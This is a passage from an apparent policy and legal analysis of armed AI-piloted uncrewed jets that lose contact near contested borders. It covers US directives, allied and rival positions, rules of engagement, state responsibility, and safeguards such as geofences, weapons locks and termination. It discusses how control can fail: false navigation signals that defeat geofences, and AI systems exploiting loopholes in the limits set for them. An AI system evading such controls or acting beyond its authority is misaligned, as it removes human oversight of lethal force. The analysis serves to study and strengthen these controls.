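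Deleting the 2012 clause changed less in practice than it might seem, because the clause was a condition for approval through the ordinary channels, and senior officials could still approve a weapon that did not meet it. A jet that picks its own targets when out of contact could be approved under either version, though generally only by senior officials.

The deletion matters more for unplanned behaviour. The 2012 clause required designers to ensure that a drone would not choose new targets when its link failed, so they had to consider that situation specifically. Whether the 2023 rule applies depends on how the weapon is intended to work. A jet with no intended autonomous mode could still choose new targets because of a fault, and its developers may never have sought a senior review.

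General rules on safety and testing still apply to that jet. The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, so a careful test team would cut the link and watch what happened. But the directive no longer has a sentence specifically about losing the link, so a team under pressure to finish can't be held to one. The Fire Scout's faulty lost-link routine shows why such a sentence is useful.

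Human Rights Watch criticised several other changes in 2023, including the removal of references to "control", but did not discuss this one. An official told the organisation that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. That doesn't explain the missing clause, which was about selecting targets and did not use the word "control".

### An armed jet that only strays

None of these rules on targets would stop a jet from crossing a border with its missiles locked. The directive covers armed uncrewed aircraft, but its stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A jet that flies 30 km into a neighbouring country and returns without firing has not used force, so its flight is not an unintended engagement.

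The directive's definition of failure covers any inability of a system to perform as intended, whatever the cause, so a jet that strays has failed. But under the same definition, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels. A developer could therefore meet this part of the directive with a jet that almost never attacks the wrong target but often gets lost.

The following cases show where the 2023 version draws its lines.

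| What happens after the aircraft loses its link | How the 2023 directive treats it |
|---|---|
| An unarmed reconnaissance drone strays over the border | Outside the directive |
| An armed jet strays with its missiles locked | The jet is covered, but it has made no unintended engagement |
| The jet attacks a target its pilot had already selected | Semi-autonomous, with no senior review |
| The jet is designed to choose new targets and attacks one | Autonomous, with a senior review unless an exemption applies |
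| The jet attacks a new target because of a fault | A failure that design and testing should have made unlikely |
| The jet is designed to choose a radar and jam it | Autonomous, but usually exempt from senior review |

The review categories in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 poorly reflect what would worry a neighbouring state, as electronic jamming shows. The directive exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, not people. The 2012 version gave some kinds of electronic attack as an example, and the 2023 version keeps the exemption without the example. Jamming a radar destroys nothing, but air forces often do it just before an attack. If an uncrewed jet near a contested border started jamming air-defence radars while out of contact, the neighbour might be more alarmed than if the jet had crossed the border without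 jamming.

Some general requirements do apply to movement. Tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. A serious test of an uncrewed jet would include false navigation signals and a broken communications link. Testers must also analyse unexpected behaviour and, when the Pentagon's chief of operational testing directs it, test each new or revised operating state of the system. A mode that starts when the link fails could count as such a state.

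One of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 version of its autonomous weapons directive applies to weapons, comes closest to covering an aircraft that strays over a border. It requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Crossing a border by mistake is unintended behaviour. If operators can't switch the jet off because the link is down, designers would need to give it a way to recognise the problem and turn back or end the flight on its own. The principle does not explicitly require this, and a developer might argue that an off switch that depends on a working link is enough.

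A recent review suggests that the Pentagon applies its broader AI guidance unevenly. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six tenets of responsible AI, which grew out of the ethical principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets came in a memo, not a department instruction.

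Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, though the sample is small and some projects were at an early stage. But the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, so it has few people to help project teams turn broad principles into tests of what a jet does without a communications link.

Directive 3000.09 is a weapons policy and should not be expected to set flight rules. Other rules govern where military aircraft may fly, including safety certification, flight authorisations and mission orders. A government would normally use these to set a minimum distance from a border or a deadline for turning home. The Pentagon has published little of this for CCA, and a neighbouring state could not learn from the directive whether a jet would turn back.

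### American policy in 2026

In April 2026 the US military revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how commanders choose targets, but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported on it in June, in an article that NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine's new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a human monitors. The chapter adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

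This forecast does not authorize anyone to field such a system. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the laws of war and their rules of engagement. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Still, a forecast in official doctrine can influence what officers ask engineers to build. If human supervision comes to mean watching and stepping in, it will depend on the link even more than it does now, because a jet that attacks unless someone objects can still attack when the link fails, whereas one that needs approval first cannot.

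The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is a stronger commitment than the directive requires, and it may well describe current practice. But the Pentagon did not define "critical operational decisions", and it can change a press statement without notice. Most people would call sending an armed jet across a contested border a critical decision, but no person makes that decision when the jet crosses by mistake with its link down.

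Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He added that people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended. Like the directive's main purpose, his condition concerns where the weapons land and doesn't address where the aircraft goes.

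On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. It may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without publishing it. Until a replacement is published, the 2023 version is the best public guide to the rules.

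The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action when needed. This definition is not limited to attacks, so if the new directive applied it to armed aircraft, it would also cover a jet that flies to the wrong place. Under such a directive, a jet that lost contact with its operators would not be controllable unless its own software could do the monitoring and correcting. But the Pentagon could read the definition more loosely and decide that a jet is controllable if its operators can correct it most of the time, or after it lands.

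Private companies' right to impose their own limits is also in dispute. The AI company Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out using its technology in fully autonomous weapons, AP reports, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it in any way it considered lawful. Anthropic sued after the administration tried to stop federal agencies from using its chatbot and to label the company a supply chain risk. The memorandum now requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use. The dispute was over a general-purpose AI model, not software that flies jets, but the requirement would also apply to a CCA supplier that wanted to build in a limit the Air Force could not remove.

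Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The command does not exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the planned budget and purchasing powers may need new legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with its own authority over operational testing.

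A Pentagon memo of 30 November set deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin limited operations by 1 October. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange" by making the enemy spend more than the United States. The mission statement does not mention human supervision.

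The command would have to obey Directive 3000.09 like any other command. The directive forbids combatant commanders to use or modify an autonomous weapon in ways that need senior approval until they get that approval. Each service now writes its own tactics and training for autonomous weapons, so the Air Force and the Navy could give similar jets different lost-link routines, a problem the directive leaves open. A joint command could set one standard for flights near contested borders and tell pilots and controllers what to expect. But its leaders will face pressure to field aircraft quickly, and it is not clear that the Air Force would hand over control of its CCA.

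### Britain, NATO, China and Russia

Other governments have made similar promises but published fewer rules to support them. In its 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft, the United Kingdom said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But the doctrine defined an autonomous system as one that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which hardly any machine could do at the time. Under that definition, Britain could have built a jet that selected its own targets without breaking its promise. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition as out of step with those of other governments.

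In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The policy lets people exercise control by setting limits in advance, without supervising in real time. The ministry gave the example of a ship that must fire at hypersonic missiles faster than its crew can react. In 2024 it issued JSP 936, a set of internal rules on dependable AI that its staff must follow. Britain therefore has a binding process for managing AI risks, but like the United States it has no published rule that a person must approve every attack or stay in contact with every armed jet.

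NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out principles that its members agreed to follow. One closely resembles the Pentagon's principle on unintended behaviour and includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy is a political commitment, and each member decides how to apply it to its own aircraft. NATO's technical standards are more specific. STANAG 4671, its airworthiness standard for larger fixed-wing drones, calls for an established strategy for the loss of the command link, and members that adopt the standard apply it when they certify aircraft. This requirement addresses the problem of a straying jet more directly than any of the statements about human judgment, although a jet with an approved strategy can still fail to carry it out.

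China told UN talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. It described such weapons so narrowly that few real designs would qualify. Among other features, they would have to be impossible to stop once started, attack indiscriminately, and be able to learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expected. An AI-piloted jet that has lost its link can't be stopped while the link is down, but it could easily lack the other features and fall outside the ban. In a 2021 position paper, China called more broadly for weapons to stay under human control. Both are diplomatic statements and don't show what Chinese air force officers must do when a jet loses its link.

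Russia opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons and argues that the existing laws of war are enough. In papers for the same UN talks, it has accepted that people should keep control and listed ways to do so, such as limiting a weapon's targets, area and operating time and letting an operator intervene or switch it off. It insists that each state should choose its own methods. The list overlaps a good deal with the American directive, but the papers do not commit Russian commanders to any of the listed measures.

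## Rules of engagement and law for uncrewed aircraft near borders

Rules outside Directive 3000.09 govern where an armed jet may fly. International law protects the state whose border the jet crosses, and its owner's rules of engagement limit what the jet may do when it meets another aircraft. Most of these rules assume that someone in the cockpit can see a signal, hear a warning or judge what another pilot intends.

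### What a state may do in its own airspace

The 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international aviation, recognises every state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. McGill University's *The Curious Case of the Wayward Balloons* explains that the International Court of Justice regards this as long-established customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Most of the Convention covers only civil aircraft, but Article 3 forbids state aircraft, including military ones, to fly over another state's territory without its permission. The article makes no exception for uncrewed aircraft, so a state whose jet crosses a border after losing contact has broken the rule unless it has a legal excuse.

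Civil aircraft have a protection under the Chicago Convention that military aircraft lack. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner's crew had apparently left the autopilot holding a compass heading instead of following the planned route. States responded by adding Article 3 bis, which requires them to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The lawyer Oliver Lissitzyn, who reviewed early Cold War cases in 1953, concluded that a state must not expose an intruding aircraft and its occupants to danger out of proportion to the harm the state reasonably fears. That test does little to protect an aircraft with no occupants.

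Declaring an air defence identification zone does not give a state the right to bar foreign military aircraft from international airspace, because no state can own the high seas or the air above them. A state can require aircraft bound for its own airspace to identify themselves, because it controls entry to that airspace. When China declared its East China Sea zone in November 2013, it demanded flight plans from all aircraft entering and threatened "defensive emergency measures" against those that did not cooperate. Within days, the United States flew two B-52 bombers through the zone without telling China. A state would likewise be within its rights to have an AI-piloted jet circle out of contact over international waters in such a zone.

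An illegal border crossing is usually much less serious than an armed attack, which triggers a state's right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. It judged gravity by scale and effects, and distinguished an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident". A single jet that strays across a border without firing almost certainly falls below that threshold. The United States holds instead that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, but a jet that only crosses a border has probably not used force.

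The threshold matters most after a state has stopped the intruding jet. Lawyers disagree about whether shooting down a military intruder counts as self-defence or falls under a separate power to police airspace, but states generally claim the right to do it. Bombing the airfield the jet came from requires a much stronger justification, normally an armed attack that has happened or is imminent. A government that believes the jet is the first of many may think it has that justification, and will have to decide whether to strike before it can check whether more are coming.

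### Signals that nobody sees

Under international civil aviation rules, a fighter pilot intercepting an unknown aircraft flies slightly above and ahead of it, usually to its left, and rocks the fighter's wings. The other pilot rocks the wings in reply and follows. The fighter pilot also calls on 121.5 MHz, the emergency radio frequency. Military pilots use similar signals with one another.

If an intercepted jet has no crew and has lost its link, the interceptor's wing-rocking signal will go unnoticed unless the jet's software can recognise it through the cameras. The operator also can't hear the interceptor's radio calls through the jet, which normally relays them over the same link. A ground station within range might hear the interceptor directly and answer, but it could not control the jet.

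Signals can fail even when an aircraft has a crew to see them. In 1983 the Soviet pilot fired warning bursts from his cannon past the Korean airliner, but the shells were armour-piercing rounds without tracer, which are hard to see at night. The airliner's crew gave no sign of noticing them.

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains an unclassified menu of rules that any country can adapt. Its four authors were serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States. The ways it suggests to find out what an approaching force intends include spoken questions and warnings, visual signals, noise and warning shots, all of which work only if somebody notices them.

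Another suggested test would still work with an uncrewed jet. The fighter pilot can change course and speed and watch whether the other aircraft keeps up an attack profile. If the jet continues to circle, it is probably following a stored route. But an AI-piloted jet told to keep an unidentified aircraft in view would turn to follow the fighter, and the fighter's pilot might mistake that for an attack.

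Cole and colleagues also list failure to respond to such measures as a possible sign of hostile intent. A jet out of contact will therefore look more threatening with each unanswered call. They stress that no checklist can settle whether intent is hostile, so an officer who suspects a lost link could give the silence less weight.

Soldiers in Afghanistan faced a version of this problem when they had to decide whether to fire at a vehicle speeding towards a checkpoint (Gaston, 2017). The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference for US military lawyers, recommends slowing such vehicles with signs, barricades and warning shots, partly because the driver's reaction helps soldiers judge intent. If there is no driver, these steps still take time, but soldiers learn much less from them.

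### National rules on shooting down drones

Some European governments have made it easier for their forces to fire at drones. In February 2025, Romania's parliament passed a law that gave the country's forces a clear legal basis for destroying drones that enter Romanian airspace illegally in peacetime. Romania's defence council approved detailed rules in September 2025. Also in September 2025, Lithuania's parliament voted to let the army shoot down any drone that violates Lithuanian airspace.

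Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in September 2025 that Poland would shoot down, without discussion, objects that violated its territory and flew over it. He was more cautious about unclear cases, such as Russian fighters that had flown over a Polish drilling platform outside territorial waters. His statement described the government's intentions and was not a new law, but it used the same boundary as international law, the edge of sovereign airspace.

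These governments were responding to cheap attack and decoy drones launched in a neighbouring war. Rules that refer to drones or uncrewed aircraft could also cover a fighter-sized jet that costs millions of dollars and belongs to a state these governments are trying not to fight. An officer already authorised to destroy drones may shoot down such a jet before any minister has considered whether to treat it differently.

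Shooting down an uncrewed aircraft also avoids an important constitutional objection. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have violated innocent passengers' human dignity by deliberately killing them. The court found no such violation in firing at an aircraft with nobody aboard. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a similar power over civil aircraft in 2008. Neither case concerned military intruders, but the rulings help explain why a parliament can approve quick action against drones that it would not accept against crewed aircraft.

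### What the owner's rules of engagement permit

The US military's standing rules of engagement date from 2005 and were still in force when the *Operational Law Handbook* reprinted their unclassified parts in 2020; the rest is secret. Such rules are meant partly to ensure that commanders follow national policy when they cannot reach their superiors. In that sense they cover lost contact, but they were written for trained people to apply.

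The American rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or designated people or property. Force used directly to impede US forces' mission also counts. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of either kind. "Imminent" does not have to mean immediate, and US forces judge whether force is imminent from all the facts they know at the time.

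Under the principle of unit self-defence, a US unit commander always has the right and duty to defend the unit and other nearby US forces against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. If time and circumstances permit, the commander should first warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. The force used may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what a decisive response requires.

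Countries differ on how far these powers go. According to Cole and colleagues, some treat unit self-defence as a right but not a duty, and some let senior commanders restrict it. Jets of the same model in an allied force might therefore respond differently to the same threat.

The rules also differ in how they treat actions they do not mention. The American rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted. The Sanremo menu is restrictive, so a commander has no authority beyond self-defence unless a rule grants it. Programmers would have to choose one of these approaches for every situation they had not foreseen. The restrictive approach is safer near a contested border because the jet would not have permission to act in a situation the programmers had missed.

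Some rules of engagement would be fairly easy to put into software. The Sanremo menu includes a ban on approaching within a stated distance of a stated area, which is similar to a geofence. It also lets a senior commander withhold a rule until they specifically approve its use. If a jet loses contact before the approval arrives, the rule should stay inactive.

Rules of engagement are harder to keep current when an aircraft is out of contact. For soldiers' reminder cards, the *Operational Law Handbook* suggests printing an "as of" date, or changing the colour of the card and destroying the old ones. If a commander tightens the rules after a jet has lost its link, the jet will keep applying the looser version.

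### Whether an empty aircraft may fire to save itself

If a foreign fighter fires a missile at an AI-piloted jet that is out of contact over international waters, few lawyers would object to the jet turning away, releasing decoys or destroying the missile. More might object if the jet fired at the fighter, because that could kill the pilot to protect an uncrewed aircraft.

The unclassified American rules do not make clear whether an uncrewed aircraft may return fire when attacked. An attack on the jet could count as an attack on US forces or designated property, which would entitle a commander to respond. But the right of unit self-defence belongs to the commander, who cannot exercise it through a jet that has lost its link. The commander could order the jet before take-off to return fire if attacked, but would then be deciding before any attack had occurred, without the facts that the rules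 require commanders to weigh.

Under the Sanremo menu, an uncrewed jet looks more like property than a unit. Using deadly force to protect property counts as self-defence only if losing the property would endanger someone's life. A jet shielding a crewed fighter from missiles might meet that test. For a jet on a lone patrol, whoever drafts the rules must decide whether to forbid force in defence of the military's own property, allow only non-deadly force, or allow deadly force. Cole and colleagues point out that some countries' laws limit deadly force in defence of property, so some air forces may not have all three options.

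The jet's position also affects any claim of self-defence. If it is attacked over international waters, its owner could claim that the attack was illegal. That claim would be much weaker inside the neighbour's airspace, where the neighbour may have been entitled to fire. A jet whose navigation system wrongly places it over open sea could cross the border and return fire. Self-defence can also include pursuing an attacker that remains a threat, which might take the jet across the border. Rules of engagement can and should forbid such pursuit near a contested border.

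An aircraft that fires back could also lose the main political advantage of having no crew, because it might kill someone, and the teams in Lin-Greenberg's wargame showed restraint when nobody had died.

### The 2023 exemption

American policy has made it easier to develop weapons that defend uncrewed aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets without special approval only when they defended crewed platforms or installations with people in them against a sudden attack or one with many missiles at once. This exemption did not cover weapons that selected humans as targets.

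The 2023 version from the Department of Defense adds an exemption from senior review for operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against "materiel targets" (equipment). Unlike the exemption for defending crewed platforms, the new exemption does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack.

Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" could cover a great deal, because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be described as defensive. He gave the example of a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon that wandered near enemy tanks. The robot could fight them without senior approval for the weapon, provided that it did not target people, though tanks usually have people inside.

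An incoming missile is plainly a materiel target, but a crewed fighter is less clearly one because it has a person in it. On Kallenborn's reading, developers could treat the fighter as a materiel target and, without senior review, arm an uncrewed jet with an autonomous weapon to use against it. A narrower reading would limit the exemption to missiles and uncrewed aircraft. The text does not clearly rule out either reading.

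The words "operator-supervised" limit the exemption more clearly. The directive uses them for weapons whose operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A jet designed to defend itself after losing its link would have no such operator, so its developers would struggle to claim the exemption for that mode. However, Breaking Defense read a neighbouring exemption, for networked defence of installations, as still allowing a weapon to fire if the network failed and nobody was on site. If the Pentagon took the same view of uncrewed jets, a jet designed to be supervised might qualify for the exemption even if it fired without supervision.

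The exemption only removes a step in approving a weapon. Commanders must still follow the law and their rules of engagement when they use an exempted weapon, and they could prohibit firing it near a border.

### Why hostile intent is hard to program

Software can detect some hostile acts, such as a missile launch, though its sensors may be wrong. Identifying hostile intent requires a judgement about what somebody is about to do. Cole and colleagues say that hostile intent requires both the capability and the intention to attack, and that forces should consider intelligence and the political situation as well as the other side's movements.

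Suppose a foreign fighter flies straight at an AI-piloted jet near a disputed border. The jet is flying at 900 km/h and the fighter at 1,100 km/h, so the gap closes by about 33 km a minute. If the jet detects the fighter at 60 km, they will meet in 108 seconds. A programmer might set the jet to treat the fighter as hostile if it comes within 40 km, points its nose at the jet and locks on with its radar. The fighter could meet all three conditions 36 seconds after the jet detects it.

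A fighter sent to identify the jet might do the same, because its pilot has to come close to see what the aircraft is and may use radar to track it. The Sanremo handbook lists illuminating an aircraft with fire-control radar as a way to find out its intent, but also lists radar illumination as a possible sign of hostile intent. The jet's software, following the handbook, could therefore classify the fighter pilot as a threat for doing what the same handbook advises.

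Such a rule is worse because real attacks are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 close approaches in peacetime is an attack, and the software wrongly classifies 5 per cent of the harmless ones as hostile. Over 1,000 approaches, it would fire at about 50 innocent pilots and at most one attacker. The error rate would have to fall to 0.1 per cent to reduce the number of innocent pilots fired at to about one. A human pilot would also make mistakes, but might know that fighters from the same base inspect every patrol and then go home.

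An aircraft out of contact cannot receive this kind of information. Headquarters might learn over a hotline that the fighter was approaching only to observe. Under the American standard, that fact would be known to US forces and would count against a finding of hostile intent, but the uncrewed jet's software would assess intent without it.

In wartime, once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units may attack its members because they belong to that force, without waiting for a threatening act. Software then has to identify an enemy aircraft, which is difficult but does not require judging the pilot's intent. In a tense peace nobody has made that declaration, so the software would have to judge intent in the situation where a mistake could do the most damage. An air force could avoid relying on that judgement by letting an uncrewed jet respond only to an actual attack, and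 accepting that it would lose some jets.

### Whether loss of control excuses an intrusion

A government may argue that it is not legally at fault for a stray jet because it had lost control of it. The usual guide is the articles on state responsibility adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. They are not a treaty, but Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, calls them the leading authority. A state's armed forces act on its behalf, so it is normally responsible for where their aircraft go.

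Article 23 excuses a breach caused by force majeure. The state must show that an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it materially impossible to meet its obligation. It cannot rely on force majeure if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk.

The commentary on the articles, published by the United Nations, accepts force majeure when bad weather forces a state aircraft into foreign airspace by damaging it or putting it out of control. It does not excuse harm caused by neglect, even if the harm was unintended. During the First World War, German airmen bombed the Swiss town of La Chaux-de-Fonds and a French airman bombed the Swiss town of Porrentruy. Both incidents were attributed to the airmen's negligence, and in each case the country responsible undertook to punish the offenders and pay for the damage.

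A broken link is unlikely to count as an unforeseen event, because air forces expect links to fail and write routines for it. The standard of impossibility is also strict. In the 1990 *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France, the tribunal required "absolute and material impossibility" and held that greater difficulty was not enough. These tests suggest the following answers for an uncrewed jet, though a court might weigh the facts differently.

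| Why the jet crossed the border | How strong the excuse is |
|---|---|
| A storm damaged its controls and carried it across | Fairly strong, as in the accepted weather cases |
| Another state fed it a false position | Arguable, if the owner took reasonable precautions against spoofing |
| Its link failed and it continued its mission as set | Weak, because the owner chose the setting and could foresee the failure |
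| Its lost-link routine had a fault that testing should have found | Weak, because this looks like neglect |
| Its software chose a path that its task permitted | Weak, because no outside force drove it across |

According to the commentary, the rule on accepted risk applies only if a state has accepted the risk unequivocally and towards the state to which it owes the obligation. An air force that privately tolerates one stray aircraft in every thousand lost links does not meet this test, because it has not told its neighbour. A government that publicly announced that its jets would carry on if jammed would come closer to meeting it. The announcement might deter jamming but lose the government a legal excuse.

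Even without such an announcement, the owner's defence may fail because its own conduct caused the situation. The commentary still allows the defence if the state contributed unwittingly and in good faith and the event was unforeseen. That might protect an owner whose engineers had taken every reasonable precaution, but would hardly help one that had knowingly set its jets to continue near a border.

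China has already made this argument for an uncrewed aircraft. In February 2023, when a large Chinese balloon was drifting across the United States, China's foreign ministry said it was a civilian airship with limited steering that winds had blown off course, and that it had entered US airspace because of force majeure. The United States called it a surveillance balloon and, despite China's claim, shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Wind is a natural force, but anyone who launches a balloon with limited steering can foresee that it may drift. No court ruled on the claim.

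Albader concludes that force majeure should not shield states from responsibility for violations caused by autonomous weapons in armed conflict. Stray flights in peacetime are a different kind of violation, but a similar argument for strictness applies. Governments would have less incentive to keep control of their aircraft if they could easily use loss of control as an excuse.

Distress, a related excuse, is even less useful to a state flying an uncrewed jet. Article 24 covers a pilot or other state agent who has no other reasonable way to save lives. In 1946 Yugoslavia's air defences twice attacked US military aircraft that had entered its airspace without permission. The United States said the aircraft had been escaping extreme danger, while Yugoslavia said such frequent violations could only be deliberate. Marshal Tito then forbade his forces to fire on unauthorised flights, and his government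 asked the United States to prevent them except in emergencies or bad weather. The American argument relied on the danger to the people on board, so it would not apply to an uncrewed jet.

Under the articles, a state with no excuse for a violation must end it and make amends. For a stray jet, that might mean an apology, payment for any damage and a promise to change the jet's settings. The articles do not allow the injured state to punish the violation with force, so a state that admits fault quickly may face few legal consequences.

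## Technical limits and agreements between states

Law mostly determines who is to blame after an aircraft has crossed a border. To make crossings less common, an air force can build limits into its aircraft, and governments can agree in advance how their aircraft will behave near each other and how they will report one that strays across the border.

### What each safeguard can do

An air force can combine several safeguards, but each has gaps and each gives up something in a fight.

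| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Software choosing a path over a known line | A false position or a disputed map | Targets and escape routes near the line are out of reach |
| Time limit on authority to act | Hours of activity on old orders | Anything the jet does before time runs out | An enemy can jam for longer than the limit |
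| Weapons that lock at lost link | A new attack that nobody approved | Straying, chases and collisions | Jamming disarms the jet |
| Return or holding routine | An open-ended patrol out of contact | A faulty routine or an outdated route | Jamming ends the patrol or moves it back |
| Forced termination | A long flight over foreign territory | Wreckage, and possibly deaths on the ground | A false alarm destroys a sound jet |
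| Identifying beacon | Mistaken identity | The intrusion itself, and doubts about its cause | The signal gives away the jet's position |

A geofence, a return routine and most forms of termination rely on the jet's estimate of its position, so one false position can defeat all of them. A weapons lock and a time limit need only a radio receiver and a clock.

### Geofences and false positions

A geofence compares the jet's estimated distance from a stored border line with the room the jet needs to turn, and steers it away when the two are equal. Suppose a jet needs 10 km for a gentle turn, and an enemy feeds it false satellite signals that place it 30 km farther from the border than it is. When the software calculates that 10 km remain, the jet is already 20 km over the border, even though the geofence has worked as designed.

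Independent navigation sources help because an enemy has to fool all of them in the same way. A second satellite receiver adds little, since the same false signal can mislead both. Inertial sensors use no radio signals, so false ones can't mislead them. Terrain matching compares the height of the ground below with a stored map. Cruise missiles have used it for decades, but it doesn't work over the sea. A star tracker can work there if the sky above is clear.

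The software can raise an alarm when two sources disagree by more than their normal errors would explain. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors of the two sources, one common rule sets the alarm at a difference of

3 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

A satellite fix is usually accurate to about 10 metres, while an inertial position drifts by about 1.85 km an hour. An alarm set to sound when the two positions differ by three times the expected drift would allow a gap of about 5.6 km after one hour and 22 km after four. A patient enemy could shift the false satellite position gradually enough to stay just below that threshold. If the alarm does sound, comparing the two positions can't show which is wrong, but a third source often can.

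A cautious geofence would turn the jet away as soon as

D − U ≤ R,

where D is the estimated distance to the border, U is the largest error the working sources might contain, and R is the room needed to turn. If an enemy jammed satellite navigation and the jet had only its inertial sensors, it would turn away about 16 km from the border after one hour and 32 km after four. That is much safer, but it lets an enemy push a patrol steadily back without touching its communications link.

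Colijn and Podar warn that AI systems may exploit loopholes in the limits people set for them. Engineers can reduce this danger by putting the geofence in a separate, simpler program that takes over the controls when necessary. Many US Air Force F-16s carry a program of this kind, which pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground, and the service credits it with saving more than ten pilots. A separate program could stop an AI pilot from cutting through a buffer zone to get a better view, but it would not correct an error in the aircraft's calculated position.

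### Locks and time limits

If a weapons lock engages only when the software detects a lost link, a fault like the Fire Scout's could leave the missiles unlocked. A safer design keeps them locked unless the jet has received a valid coded message within, say, the past ten seconds. The missiles would then stay locked if the link broke or the receiver failed, even if the software detected neither fault. Each message needs a time stamp, or an enemy could record one and replay it.

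A time limit on authority to act is cruder. Planners might let the mission software run for ten minutes after the last contact and then hand over to the return routine. This keeps the jet from acting on very old orders, but at 900 km/h it can fly 150 km in ten minutes, far enough to cross a border 50 km away. The limit works best together with a geofence, because the jet's internal clock keeps running even when the position estimate that the geofence relies on is wrong.

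### Termination and wreckage

Where an aircraft lands after forced termination depends on how the system ends the flight. If the system only cuts the engine at 10,000 m, a jet that glides 8 m forward for every metre it drops could travel another 80 km. If it makes the jet tumble, the descent is much steeper. Ignoring air resistance, the fall takes √(2h/g), or about 45 seconds, and a jet flying at 250 m/s would move about 11 km forward. To keep the wreckage on its own side of the border, the system has to act at least that far short of it. The link may well be down at that point, so the software has to be able to trigger termination without an operator.

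Once a jet has crossed the border, terminating its flight replaces an intrusion with a crash on the neighbour's territory. A jet 30 km inside the border could be out again about two minutes after turning round. Bringing it down would end the intrusion about two minutes sooner, but would leave several tonnes of wreckage, perhaps with live missiles, where it might kill someone. The neighbour could also examine the jet's secret equipment, as Iran did with the RQ-170. Flying home is therefore better for a jet that can still navigate. Termination makes sense mainly for a jet that can't, but such a jet also can't determine what it will fall on.

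False alarms are another problem. If one in every 1,000 lost links would lead to a jet straying, and the termination system wrongly fires in one of every 100 lost links, the air force would destroy about ten jets that would not have strayed for each stray it stopped.

### A beacon that comes on when the link fails

A jet could stay silent during a normal patrol and switch on a beacon only after losing contact for several minutes or coming within a set distance of the border. The beacon might transmit the jet's owner, position and heading, and confirmation that its weapons were locked. Civil aviation has precedents, such as the lost-link transponder code and the identification signals that US rules require from most registered drones.

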